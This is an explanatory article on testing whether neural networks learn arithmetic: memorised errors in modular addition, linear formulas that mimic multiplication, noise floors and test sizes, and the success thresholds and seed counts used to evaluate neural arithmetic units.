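The table below compares the two networks with a lookup table that guesses when a pair is missing. The figures for the lookup table and in the last column were calculated, not measured.

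| Model | Training pairs, 35% of answers random | Held-out pairs, correct answers | Held-out pairs, 35% of answers random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Network without weight decay | near 100% | near 100% | about 65% |
| Network with strong weight decay | about 65% | near 100% | about 65% |

Held-out pairs distinguish the lookup table from the two networks, even if the test answers are noisy. Because both networks have learned the rule, held-out pairs can't tell them apart, and only the training score shows which one has also stored the errors.

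Doshi and colleagues found that the network without weight decay used largely separate hidden units to add and to recall memorised answers. The weights of some units followed a regular wave, as in the rotation method, while those of others had no such pattern. Removing the least regular units first eliminated the wrong answers the network had memorised, but it still added correctly, whereas removing the most regular units first left it unable to add and preserved the errors.

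Liu and Lu made up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Their training set was half of the addition table modulo 113, so at 80% it contained about 5,100 wrong answers and 1,300 right ones. They tested on correct answers, which was essential because a perfect adder would have scored only 20% if 80% of the test answers had also been wrong.

The networks' raw answers to held-out pairs were poor at this noise level. For each hidden unit, Liu and Lu then found the strongest wave in its output weights, kept the wave of that frequency in all of the unit's weights and deleted the rest. The stripped-down network got almost every held-out pair right. A second network, made from the deleted parts, mostly retained the memorised errors. Liu and Lu conclude that the original network had learned the rule, but that fitting so many wrong answers masked the rule in its output.

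The rule probably came from training rather than from the filter. Whoever designs the filter has to know in advance that the solution consists of waves, but addition also requires the waves to line up. The starting position of a unit's output wave has to equal the sum of the starting positions of its two input waves, or their difference for subtraction. Liu and Lu found that both relations held approximately in their trained networks, and the filter does nothing to create them. Applying the same filter to a network trained entirely on random answers would be a more direct check.

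The filter worked less well on a transformer, where a version of it raised held-out accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Liu and Lu also tried removing whole units, as Doshi and colleagues had done, but this helped much less than the filter. In Liu and Lu's networks, the same units seem to have held parts of the rule along with some of the errors. The difference may come from network design, since Doshi and colleagues used units that squared their inputs in their main experiments, and most of Liu and Lu's units did not.

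These hidden abilities matter little to someone who wants to use the model. A network that gives wrong sums when run unmodified does not add, whatever a researcher could extract from it. The abilities matter more to someone trying to explain a low score, because the network may have failed to learn the rule, or may have learned it but also memorised errors that mask it.

### Whether the network understands addition

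Some philosophers describe the change from memorising to generalising in stronger terms. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls modular addition the clearest of four examples of a move from memorisation to "genuine systematic understanding". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar claim about the network of Nanda and colleagues, using the term "principled understanding".

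On Freeborn's definition, a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising it, and the system can use the model to work out the property. Fixed conventions must also connect the parts of the model to the thing. Freeborn separates memorising from understanding partly by length of description. A lookup table gets longer with every pair it covers, while a rule for adding stays the same length.

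Freeborn trained a transformer on 60% of the pairs modulo 113 and observed the same late jump in held-out accuracy. The network's output scores consisted mainly of a few frequencies, as one would expect if they depended on the sum of the two numbers and not on each pair separately. Freeborn wrongly states that the network would keep memorising indefinitely without weight decay, citing Power and colleagues, whose million-step division run generalised without it.

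One objection is that completing the table does not show that a network has learned addition rather than multiplication. Power and colleagues observed that, because their networks received only unrelated symbols, addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out 0) were the same task with the symbols renamed. In a smaller case, if we rename 0, 1, 2 and 3 in addition modulo 4 as 1, 2, 4 and 3, the sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 3, which is correct multiplication modulo 5, and so does every other entry. A network that has completed the table has therefore learned both operations equally well, and only the people who assign numbers to the symbols can say which it is doing.

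Freeborn's definition allows a possible reply, because it includes the conventions linking symbols to numbers in the system that understands. But this gives much of the credit to the people who chose the conventions. Freeborn acknowledges that the conventions do "substantial work" and that nothing in the example suggests a general grasp of arithmetic.

The objection to the word "addition" seems sound. But the held-out scores and the analysis of the weights still support the narrower claim that the network has learned the pattern common to both tables. People who doubt that any machine understands anything can accept that claim too, since Freeborn deliberately uses a thin notion of understanding that requires neither awareness nor a grasp of meaning.

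## A linear formula that passes for multiplication

A tester can check every case of modular addition because its table is finite. With decimal numbers, there are infinitely many pairs even between 1 and 2, so the tester has to draw pairs at random, and almost every pair will be new to the model. That rules out a lookup table, but a formula that works only within a limited range can still score very well. For multiplication, it can do so without multiplying the two numbers together.

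### An average error of one twelfth

Suppose a tester draws x and y independently and uniformly from 1 to 2 and asks a model for their product. Let u = x − 1.5 and v = y − 1.5, the distances from the middle of the range. Then

xy = (1.5 + u)(1.5 + v) = 2.25 + 1.5u + 1.5v + uv.

The first three terms equal 1.5x + 1.5y − 2.25, which is a linear formula, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Its error is the remaining term, uv, or (x − 1.5)(y − 1.5). That term averages zero and is uncorrelated with x and y, so no linear formula has a smaller mean squared error.

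A number drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 has a variance of 1/12, so u² and v² each average 1/12. Because x and y are independent, the formula's MSE, which is the average of u²v², is 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, is 1/12, or about 0.083. The error is largest when both numbers are at an end of the range, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For 2 × 2, the formula gives 3.75 instead of 4.

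Researchers often report the share of variance explained, or R², which is 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the right answers. The terms 1.5u and 1.5v each contribute 27/144 to the variance of the products, and uv contributes 1/144. The formula misses only uv, so it explains 54/55 of the variance, or 98.2%, on unseen pairs. A larger test with numbers between 1 and 2 would only measure this share more precisely.

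Explaining 98% of the variance in this range is therefore no evidence that a network multiplies. A tester can judge such a score by comparing it with a baseline, a model designed to be unable to do the task. A program that always answers 2.25, the average product, has an RMSE of 0.618, and a network could cut that error sevenfold by learning only the linear formula. The linear formula is a more useful baseline because it comes close to the product without multiplying the inputs.

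In *Neural Status Registers*, Faber and Wattenhofer (2020) trained a small network to detect whether two whole numbers from −10 to 9 were equal. It was right on 95% of the training pairs because it had learned to answer "no" every time, and only 20 of the 400 pairs are equal. On a test with as many equal pairs as unequal ones, it scored 50%.

### The same formula beyond 2

Some benchmarks for arithmetic networks train on numbers from 1 to 2 and test on numbers from 2 to 6. In the wider range, x − 1.5 runs from 0.5 to 4.5, and its square averages 91/12, or about 7.6. The same is true of y − 1.5, so the formula's MSE is (91/12)², or about 57.5, and its RMSE is about 7.6, 91 times its RMSE in the training range. Its answers are all too small, and its MSE exceeds the variance of the products, 44.4, so a program that always answered 16, the average product in this range, would have a lower MSE.

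| Function | RMSE, 1 to 2 | RMSE, 2 to 6 | Answer for 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2.25 | 0.618 | 15.3 | 2.25 |
| 1.5x + 1.5y − 2.25 | 0.083 | 7.6 | 27.75 |
| xy | 0 | 0 | 100 |

### Networks that turn linear

Trained networks can fail in much the same way. The most common kind of hidden unit, the ReLU, passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network of such units can only join straight pieces together, so it must become linear somewhere far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that their networks became linear almost immediately outside the training range. The straight lines they fitted to the predictions there always explained more than 99% of the variance.

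Xu and colleagues also proved a version of this for two-layer networks of infinite width, trained in infinitely small steps on squared error. As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the difference between the slope and that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to deeper networks. When x and y increase together, xy grows as the square of the distance, so the output of such a network falls further and further below it. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks did fail on quadratic functions, which include xy.

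Xu and colleagues proved, however, that an idealised ReLU network can learn a linear function exactly, for all inputs, if the training data extend from the origin in every direction. For addition of two numbers, the four pairs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) would be enough. Pairs of numbers between 1 and 2 do not meet this condition, because they all lie above and to the right of the origin. A ReLU network trained only on such pairs may therefore add wrongly outside that range, even though its design suits addition.

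In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the constructed case, training a network on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2. Its average error was 1.2% of the average right answer within that range and 85.1% between 2 and 10. The best straight line for x² between 1 and 2 is 3x − 2.17, which would do better than the network between 2 and 10, with an error of about 62% by the same measure.

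Aguilar and colleagues also trained a network on a chemical rate equation that contains the product of two concentrations. The error rose from 0.5% within the training range to 24.4% outside it. When they supplied the product as an input, ordinary linear regression made no error in either range, but a network with the same input still had an error of 16.9% outside the training range.

Networks of other designs fail differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks to x² between −3 and 3. One with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. One with GELU units, a smooth variant of the ReLU common in language models, gave about 1,100 for an input of 200, where the right answer is 40,000. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that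 a single layer that rescales a network's internal signals keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded. This prevents absurdly large answers, but products grow without limit, so a bounded network must eventually get them wrong too.

Networks that process images or text often behave differently, with outputs that tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*). This constant is the single answer that fits the training data best. For a network trained with squared error to multiply two numbers from 1 to 2, it is 2.25, the weakest baseline in the table. Rocha and colleagues point out that a moderate answer like this arouses less suspicion than an extreme one.

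One remedy is to build multiplication into the network. Wu and colleagues proved that networks whose layers multiply signals together can follow a curve beyond the training range, though the number of multiplications limits the curve's degree. They also give a condition on the training data for such a network to recover a quadratic function exactly. That condition cannot be sufficient for xy, because the four pairs that suffice for addition satisfy it and xy is 0 for all four. A function that always returns 0 therefore fits these examples as well as the product does.

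### The noise floor

The test labels have been exact so far. Suppose instead that each label is the true product plus a random error, independent of x and y, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that multiplies perfectly then has an MSE of 0.3², or 0.0900, because it misses each label by exactly the noise. The linear formula's own error adds 1/144 to this noise floor, for an MSE of 0.0969. With exact labels, only the linear formula had any error, but now the two scores differ by less than 8%.

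Noise also lowers the share of variance that any model can explain. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (Li, Zrimec and colleagues, 2019) derives the ceiling, which is approximately 1 minus the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the noisy labels. In the worked case, the product has a variance of 0.382 and the noise has a variance of 0.09, so the labels have a variance of 0.472. The true product therefore explains 80.9% of the variance, and the formula explains 79.5%. Someone who didn't know the ceiling might reject both as mediocre.

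A tester can estimate the floor by measuring the same thing more than once. Two noisy labels for the same product have a mean squared difference of 0.18 because both contain noise, so the tester must halve this to get the floor of 0.09. Li and colleagues criticise an earlier method that treated the disagreement between two experiments as the limit for any model. Some models in their simulations beat that supposed limit.

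They then applied their ceiling to 5,343 enzymes and their optimal temperatures. From repeated measurements, they estimated the noise at about 7.8 °C, against a spread of about 16.3 °C in the data, which put the ceiling at 0.77. Their best initial model reached only 0.42, so noise alone did not explain the low score. Adding each organism's growth temperature raised the score to 0.56 on the enzymes for which it was known.

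An error below the floor can be a sign of leaked test answers, as with the modular tables. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a study on predicting how well substances dissolve, mentions noise shared by the training and test labels as another possible cause. The error on a small test can also fall below the floor by chance. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the true product's MSE on 50 test pairs has a standard deviation of 0.018, more than twice the gap between the product and the formula.

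### How many test pairs it takes

The chance of picking the wrong function depends on how much the gap varies from test to test. Let e = uv be the formula's error on one pair and η the noise in its label. The true product's squared error is η² and the formula's is (e + η)². Subtracting one from the other gives the paired difference,

D = e² + 2eη.

Its average is 1/144, or 0.00694. The two terms have no correlation, so their variances add up:

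- The variance of 2eη is 4 × 0.09 × 1/144 = 0.0025.
- Since u⁴ and v⁴ each average 1/80, e⁴ averages 1/6,400, and the variance of e² is 1/6,400 − (1/144)² = 0.000108.

The variance of D is therefore 0.002608, and its standard deviation is 0.0511.

By the central limit theorem, the average of D over n independent test pairs is approximately normal with standard deviation 0.0511/√n, which is 0.00722 for 50 pairs. The expected gap of 0.00694 is 0.96 standard deviations above zero, so the linear formula will have a lower MSE than true multiplication in about 16.8% of tests, or one in six. If the noise is normal, the standard corrections for the skew and heavy tails of D lower this to about 16.6%.

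How many pairs would be enough? A common standard is a test at the 5% level, which declares a difference in only 5% of cases where there is none, with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The corresponding points on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number under the same normal approximation as

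n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of D / average of D)².

This comes to about 420 pairs, which must all be different because running the models again on the same pairs adds no independent observations. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy* (2018) makes this point about comparing algorithms in general.

The calculation also assumes that the tester scores both functions on the same pairs with the same labels. The term η² then cancels, which removes most of the noise. If each function had its own test set, the tester would need about 5,700 pairs for each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend paired comparison for language models because it takes no extra work.

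Even paired tests are often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned that a small test set can reliably detect only large improvements. In a public ranking of language models on 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect at the same 5% and 80% standard.

A better statistic than MSE would hardly help in the worked example. Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit on how reliably any test within the training range can choose between two functions under normal noise. With 50 pairs, an RMSE of 1/12 between the functions, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit is 83.7%. Comparing the MSEs already picks the right function about 83% of the time.

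### A wider range before a larger sample

In arithmetic, the tester can avoid noisy test labels by computing the right answers exactly. A single test pair is then enough to distinguish the linear formula from multiplication, unless one of the numbers is 1.5. Training labels may be noisy, but there is rarely a reason to keep noise in the test labels.

Widening the range helps almost as much, even if the noise stays. With normal noise and a single pair of numbers drawn from 2 to 6, the true product is closer to the label than the linear formula's answer is more than 99% of the time. Matching that with numbers between 1 and 2 would take more than 300 pairs.

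Adding training data is no substitute either. *SC3* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how well substances dissolve, estimated that its models' errors would level off well above the noise floor even with unlimited data, which suggests a limit in how the models represent molecules. A linear model of xy has the same problem, since no amount of data brings its error below 1/12 when x and y range between 1 and 2. *Into the danger zone* (2026) measured how error falls with more training data for a function that models an electrical circuit. The error fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.4 within the training range, and to the power −0.19 on a wider range. At those rates, halving the error takes about six times as many examples within the training range and nearly 40 times as many on the wider one.

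### When there are only measurements

One objection is that this advice suits arithmetic, where anyone can compute the right answer for any input. Someone predicting enzyme temperatures has only noisy measurements, limited to the range found in nature or produced in the lab.

Averaging nine measurements of each product would reduce the label noise from 0.3 to 0.1 and the required number of test pairs from about 420 to 63. But those 63 pairs would take 567 measurements, more than the roughly 420 needed when each pair is measured once. Repeats are useful for estimating the noise floor, but a tester who wants to tell two models apart should use most of the available measurements on new pairs.

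Holding out the far end of the existing data is more effective, and it requires no new or cleaner observations. Using a catalogue of planets around other stars, Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict the length of a planet's year from its distance to its star and the star's mass. They trained on 1,881 planets within half the Earth-Sun distance of their stars and tested on 481 planets further out. A network's error rose from 6.9% on the near planets to 79.0% on the far ones. A linear fit to the logarithms of the same quantities, which suits the physical law involved, had errors of 4.2% and 3.8%.

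The same approach works in the constructed case, even if no data exist beyond 2. The tester can fit a new linear formula to pairs in which both numbers are below 1.5 and test it on pairs in which both are above 1.5. Its error on the test pairs is (x − 1.25)(y − 1.25), with an RMSE of 0.27, and about 44 noisy test pairs give the same 80% power. Only a quarter of all pairs have both numbers above 1.5, so the tester would need about 175 measured pairs to get 44 of them, still far fewer than 420.

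In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues used data just past the edge of the training range to choose between candidate models of a sine wave. This method picked the right model in every trial. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data from within the range, picked it in 81.3% of trials.

This kind of split tests the fitting method rather than the finished model, because the tester will normally retrain on all the data afterward. It also removes examples from the training data in the part of the range where they may be scarcest. And it can't show what happens beyond the last measurement, where a physical relationship may change. If nobody can measure there, the tester can claim only that the model predicts well within the range of the data. That is enough for some purposes. For example, someone who only needs products of numbers between 1 and 2, and can tolerate an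 error of 0.25, can safely use the linear formula.

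## Neural arithmetic units and the threshold for success

Trask and colleagues trained networks to copy their input, and the networks failed outside their training range. The researchers also tested networks trained on numbers from −5 to 5 on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Networks of tanh units, which level off at both ends, were off by 494 on average, hardly better than the 500 from always answering 0. Networks of ReLU units were off by 84, and networks of linear units by less than 0.0001.

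These figures are averages over 100 networks, so an error of 84 could mean that all 100 were off by about that much, or that a few were far off and the rest nearly right. To measure how often training finds the right function, a tester has to mark each run as a success or a failure, which requires a threshold.

### Weights pushed towards −1, 0 and 1

Trask and colleagues responded to the copying failures with the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU), a network layer with arithmetic built into its design. It works as follows for inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

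1. Each input has a weight W = tanh(Ŵ) × σ(M̂), where training adjusts Ŵ and M̂. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid σ runs from 0 to 1. Both level off at their ends, which should push W towards −1, 0 or 1.
2. The additive path computes a = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + …. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it.
3. The multiplicative path computes m = exp(W₁ log(|x₁| + c) + W₂ log(|x₂| + c) + …), where c is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of 0. Adding logarithms multiplies the numbers, so a weight of 1 multiplies by an input and −1 divides by it.
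4. A gate g = σ(G₁x₁ + G₂x₂ + …), with trained weights G, mixes the two paths into the output, ga + (1 − g)m.

With inputs 3 and 4 and both weights at 1, the additive path gives 7 and the multiplicative path gives 12. A gate of 1 selects the sum, a gate of 0 selects the product, and a gate of 0.5 averages them to 9.5. The multiplicative path also loses minus signs, so it gives 12 for −3 × 4.

### Why one error score is hard to read

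Trask and colleagues scored each design by its MSE as a percentage of the MSE of an untrained network with random weights. Outside the training range, the NALU scored 0.0 on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Plain linear layers also scored 0.0 on addition, with an MSE of 0.0013 compared with 0.0012 for the NALU.

Scoring a model's error as a percentage of a random network's error can also make a failure look like an improvement. On division, the NALU's MSE rose from 0.06 within the training range to 0.29 outside it, but its score improved from 5.3 to 0.7 because the random network's MSE rose much more, from 1.2 to 41.6.

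After noticing that the NALU did not learn consistently, Madsen and Johansen (2019) carried out 4,800 training runs on a more general version of the original task in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*. Each example is a list of 100 numbers. The network has to sum each of two overlapping blocks of 25 numbers, then add, subtract, multiply or divide the two sums. The input doesn't mark the blocks, so the network also has to learn which numbers to use. The training numbers lie between 1 and 2, a range in which a linear formula explains 98% of the variance in the product of two numbers. The test numbers lie between 2 and 6.

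In the test, each block adds up to about 100, so the right answers are about 200 for addition, about 10,000 for multiplication, and usually within 10 of zero for subtraction. A typical error of 0.3 gives an MSE of 0.09 for both products and differences, but it would be negligible for the products and substantial for the differences.

Madsen and Johansen therefore derived a separate threshold for each task. They simulated a network that is perfect except that every weight used to add up the blocks is off by 0.00001, and took its MSE on a million examples as the threshold. They allowed this small error because computers round numbers, so even a correct network will not score exactly zero. A trained network succeeds if its MSE on the out-of-range test is below the threshold.

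The resulting thresholds differ greatly between operations. Suppose the weights that should be 1 are slightly too low and those that should be 0 are slightly too high, as in an example Madsen and Johansen gave later. The 75 numbers outside a block then add about 0.003 to its sum, and the 25 inside reduce it by about 0.001, so each block's sum is about 0.002 too high. By this calculation, the threshold is about 0.000016 for addition and 0.16 for multiplication. For subtraction, the errors in the two blocks largely cancel, and the threshold falls to about 0.000000013, more than a thousand times stricter than for addition. Success rates are therefore better for comparing designs on one operation than for comparing operations.

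Madsen and Johansen describe their criterion as mimicking exact match, but a network can pass it without being exact on large whole numbers. With weights of 0.99999, the sum of 300,000 and 200,000 comes out as 499,995. If all the weights are close to −1, 0 or 1, rounding them can make the network exact. The sparsity error that Madsen and Johansen also report is therefore useful, because it measures the largest distance between any weight and the nearest of those three values.

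### One hundred seeds

In the main comparison, Madsen and Johansen trained each design with 100 different seeds, for five million steps per run. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each success rate with a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a success rate p over n runs, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When every run fails, the simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. For 100 failed runs, Wilson's formula gives an interval from 0 to about 4%.

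| Operation | Network (two layers) | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Linear layers | 100% | 96–100% |
| Addition | Additive units | 100% | 96–100% |
| Addition | Full NALUs | 14% | 9–22% |
| Subtraction | Linear layers | 7% | 3–14% |
| Subtraction | Additive units | 100% | 96–100% |
| Subtraction | Full NALUs | 14% | 9–22% |
| Multiplication | Additive unit, then multiplicative unit | 31% | 23–41% |
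| Multiplication | Full NALUs | 0% | 0–4% |
| Division | Additive unit, then multiplicative unit | 0% | 0–4% |
| Division | Full NALUs | 0% | 0–4% |

The linear layers do best on addition because addition is a weighted sum, the only kind of function they can compute. Training only has to find the weights, and many combinations work. For example, a weight of 2 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second has the same effect as a weight of 1 in both. The successful linear networks had a sparsity error of 0.25, so they added correctly without the whole-number weights that the NALU's design favours.

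A NALU has to learn its gates as well as its weights. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, found that across 100 runs the gate settled on addition or multiplication more or less at random, regardless of which the task required. Once the gate has closed the correct path, that path gets no training signal, so the network is unlikely to recover.

The network of two NALU layers has three gates, two in the first layer and one in the second. If each gate independently had an even chance of selecting addition or multiplication, all three would select addition in one run out of eight, or 12.5%, which is close to the observed 14%. For multiplication, the same reasoning predicts a success rate of about 4%, an eighth of the 31% for the network with no gates. None of the 100 runs succeeded, which would happen only about 2% of the time at a 4% success rate, so the gates are probably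 not the only problem.

The poor result of the linear layers on subtraction is harder to explain, because subtraction is also a weighted sum. Madsen and Johansen call it interesting but give no reason. The much stricter threshold may be partly responsible. But the additive units met the same threshold in every run, so pushing weights towards whole numbers seems to help when a task requires this much precision.

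### What the best run hides

If a NALU network has a 14% chance of learning addition, a researcher who trains ten and reports only the best has a 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%, chance of reporting a success. For the ungated network on multiplication, the chance with ten runs is 98%. If Madsen and Johansen had reported only the best of their 100 runs, all three designs would have appeared to learn both addition and subtraction. An average error can make a design look worse than it is, because a few failed runs with huge errors can outweigh many good ones.

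Choosing the best run is reasonable for someone who needs only one working network and checks it on fresh data. It is less practical when the arithmetic unit is a small part of a large network. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) point out in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* that restarting a unit's training until it works may take too much compute if the rest of the network has to be retrained too.

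Testers must also choose which version of the network to judge within each run. Madsen and Johansen measured every network once per 1,000 steps, which gives 5,000 versions, or checkpoints, per run. They selected the checkpoint with the lowest error on a validation set from within the training range, then judged it on the out-of-range test. If they had selected it by its out-of-range error, a network that briefly reached good weights and then moved away from them would have counted as a success.

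Selecting checkpoints on in-range data reflects what a user can do without larger examples. But two checkpoints can have nearly the same error within the training range and very different errors outside it, so a run may produce a working network and still count as a failure if a different checkpoint is selected. The success rate measures the whole procedure, including training and selection, rather than what the design can represent.

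The result of a test also depends on how far the test range is from the training range. Faber and Wattenhofer, who adopted success-based scoring for networks that compare two numbers, trained ordinary networks on whole numbers from −10 to 9. The networks always identified the larger of two nearby numbers in the hundreds, but their accuracy fell to 96% in the thousands, 71% in the tens of thousands and about 49% in the hundreds of thousands, no better than guessing. A tester who stopped at the hundreds would have missed this decline. Stopping early is less risky with a network that only computes weighted sums, because an error in a weight has the same proportional effect on large numbers as on small ones.

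### Units with fewer choices

In *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen also proposed two simpler replacements with no gate. The Neural Addition Unit is a linear layer whose weights must stay between −1 and 1. After an initial period of free learning, training adds a penalty for weights that are far from −1, 0 and 1. The Neural Multiplication Unit computes

(W₁x₁ + 1 − W₁) × (W₂x₂ + 1 − W₂) × …,

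with every weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves x as a factor, and a weight of 0 turns the factor into 1, which has no effect on the product. The unit uses no logarithms, so it keeps minus signs, but it cannot divide.

On the same task, the addition unit succeeded in all 100 runs on both addition and subtraction. An addition unit followed by a multiplication unit succeeded on multiplication in 98 runs, compared with 31 for the older pair. Much of this improvement could have come from removing the ability to divide. When Madsen and Johansen restricted the older multiplicative unit's weights to between 0 and 1, which prevented division, it succeeded in every run. The new multiplication unit had a clearer advantage in networks with more internal values than the task required.

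No design learned division in any of the 100 runs. Madsen and Johansen trace the difficulty to inputs near 0, where even a slightly negative weight makes the output very large. They also found that no design could learn multiplication from numbers between 1.1 and 1.2.

A network can give correct outputs even when its parts don't do their intended jobs. In another experiment, Madsen and Johansen trained an image-reading network together with a multiplication unit to multiply handwritten digits. The image network could output 81 for a picture of a 9, and the unit could convert this back to 9 with a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9. They added a further penalty to prevent this.

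### Results that cannot be compared

By the time Mistry and colleagues surveyed the field, several groups had proposed improved units and tested them on nominally the same task. One group used 100 seeds and two others used 10. Training lasted from 50,000 to 5,000,000 steps, the number ranges differed, and one study defined division as 1/a instead of a/b.

Mistry and colleagues ran the units on a common benchmark with only two inputs, nine training ranges and 25 seeds per range. They set the success thresholds using the same weight error of 0.00001. The NALU's success rate on addition was 80% when the training numbers lay between 1 and 2, 16% when they lay between 0.1 and 0.2, and zero when they lay between −2 and 2.

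The gate helps to explain the zero because its value depends on the inputs. Changing the sign of every input changes the gate's value from g to 1 − g, so a gate that selects addition for 2 + 2 must select multiplication for −2 + −2. Mistry and colleagues credit this observation to the developers of the iNALU, a later unit whose gate does not depend on the inputs. The iNALU learned addition in every run on all nine ranges.

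The Neural Addition Unit also had a perfect record on addition and subtraction. But when Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs to the addition task, the unit failed on the ranges from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1. It had only needed to learn to use both inputs in the original task, but now it also had to learn which of the ten to ignore.

### Perfect scores in 2025 and 2026

Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, reports success in all 900 runs on this two-input benchmark, with 25 seeds for each combination of operation and range. The runs covered nine ranges and four operations, including division. But Curry fixed the input weights in advance, at 1 and 1 for addition and multiplication and at 1 and −1 for subtraction and division. Training adjusted only the gate values that mix the ordinary and logarithmic paths. When Curry trained the input weights too, the unit succeeded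 much less often.

The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 87% to 100% for 25 successes out of 25, but Curry notes that the unit behaves the same with every seed. Further seeds therefore mostly repeat the same experiment.

Curry's thresholds are also looser, because they come from small errors in the gate instead of the input weights. For addition, Mistry and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ on any of the nine ranges, while Curry's reaches 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The average out-of-range error across Curry's addition runs was 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. If that average is an MSE, at least some of the runs would have failed Mistry and colleagues' test.

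*Hill Space*, a project discussed on Hacker News, advertises neural networks that do "perfect arithmetic" to a precision of 10⁻¹⁶. That figure measures the accuracy of a successful network, so a design could reach it even if only one training run in a hundred succeeded. One commenter objected that the project had merely discovered that multiplying a and b by 1 and adding the results gives a + b. Another pointed out that the precision is that of the computer's own arithmetic, since the network carries out the same operations.

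*All elementary functions from a single binary operator* (2026) builds in less arithmetic. It uses trees made from one operation, e^x − ln y, which together with the number 1 can express addition, multiplication and the other functions of a scientific calculator. Training ends by rounding each weight to 0 or 1, and a successful tree reproduces its target formula with an MSE of around 10⁻³². When the researcher slightly disturbed the weights of a correct tree, training restored them in 100% of runs. From random starting weights, the correct solution became harder to find as the trees grew deeper. The 100% therefore shows that the solution is stable once found, but it is not a success rate in Madsen and Johansen's sense.

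*Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares three ways of connecting such trees, all of which can represent every target formula in the study. According to *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, the success rate for the same target ranged from 0% to 100% over more than 12,000 runs, depending on the connections and the training method.

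Other 2026 studies report far fewer runs. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) tested a small network for multiplying binary numbers with ten seeds at each of four sizes. The network succeeded in three runs with 81 weights, nine with 161, and all ten with both 321 and 641. Ten successes out of ten give an interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate, so the two larger networks may still fail fairly often. *NCPU* (2026) trained a network to imitate an eight-bit arithmetic unit in a single run of 600,000 steps, which the researchers lacked the resources to repeat. The paper limits its findings to that run. Transformers also need repeated runs, because their results on longer numbers vary with the seed.

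### How much was left to learn

A network whose design already contains addition may not have learned to add. The Hacker News commenter argued that anyone who already knows the task is a + b can skip the network. Mistry and colleagues cite a hardware study that reached a similar practical conclusion, finding that a NALU used for addition takes up 17 times the chip area of an ordinary digital adder.

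Building the operation into a network makes it easier to show that the trained network adds. If a layer's two weights are 1 and 1, its output is x₁ + x₂ for every pair of inputs, up to rounding. Inspecting the weights can therefore show that the layer adds correctly in general, which no finite set of test sums could. But the more choices the designer made in advance, the weaker the claim that the network learned addition from examples. In Madsen and Johansen's task, a linear network had to learn from examples which of 100 numbers to add. In Curry's, the unit only had to learn whether to combine two numbers directly or through their logarithms.

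Every learner needs an inductive bias, so a unit with a strong one can still learn, but some successes are more informative than others. A unit that can only add will add whatever data it receives. If a unit learns to add when trained on sums and to subtract when trained on differences, the examples must have determined which operation it performs. The Neural Addition Unit passes this test, since it learned both operations in every run.

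The case for using these units is strongest inside larger networks, where nobody knows beforehand which inputs matter or which operation to apply. Those choices caused the most trouble in the experiments. Gates settled at random, and irrelevant inputs broke otherwise perfect units. The 98% for multiplication is better evidence of learning than Curry's 100%, because the network had to select its inputs as well as combine them.

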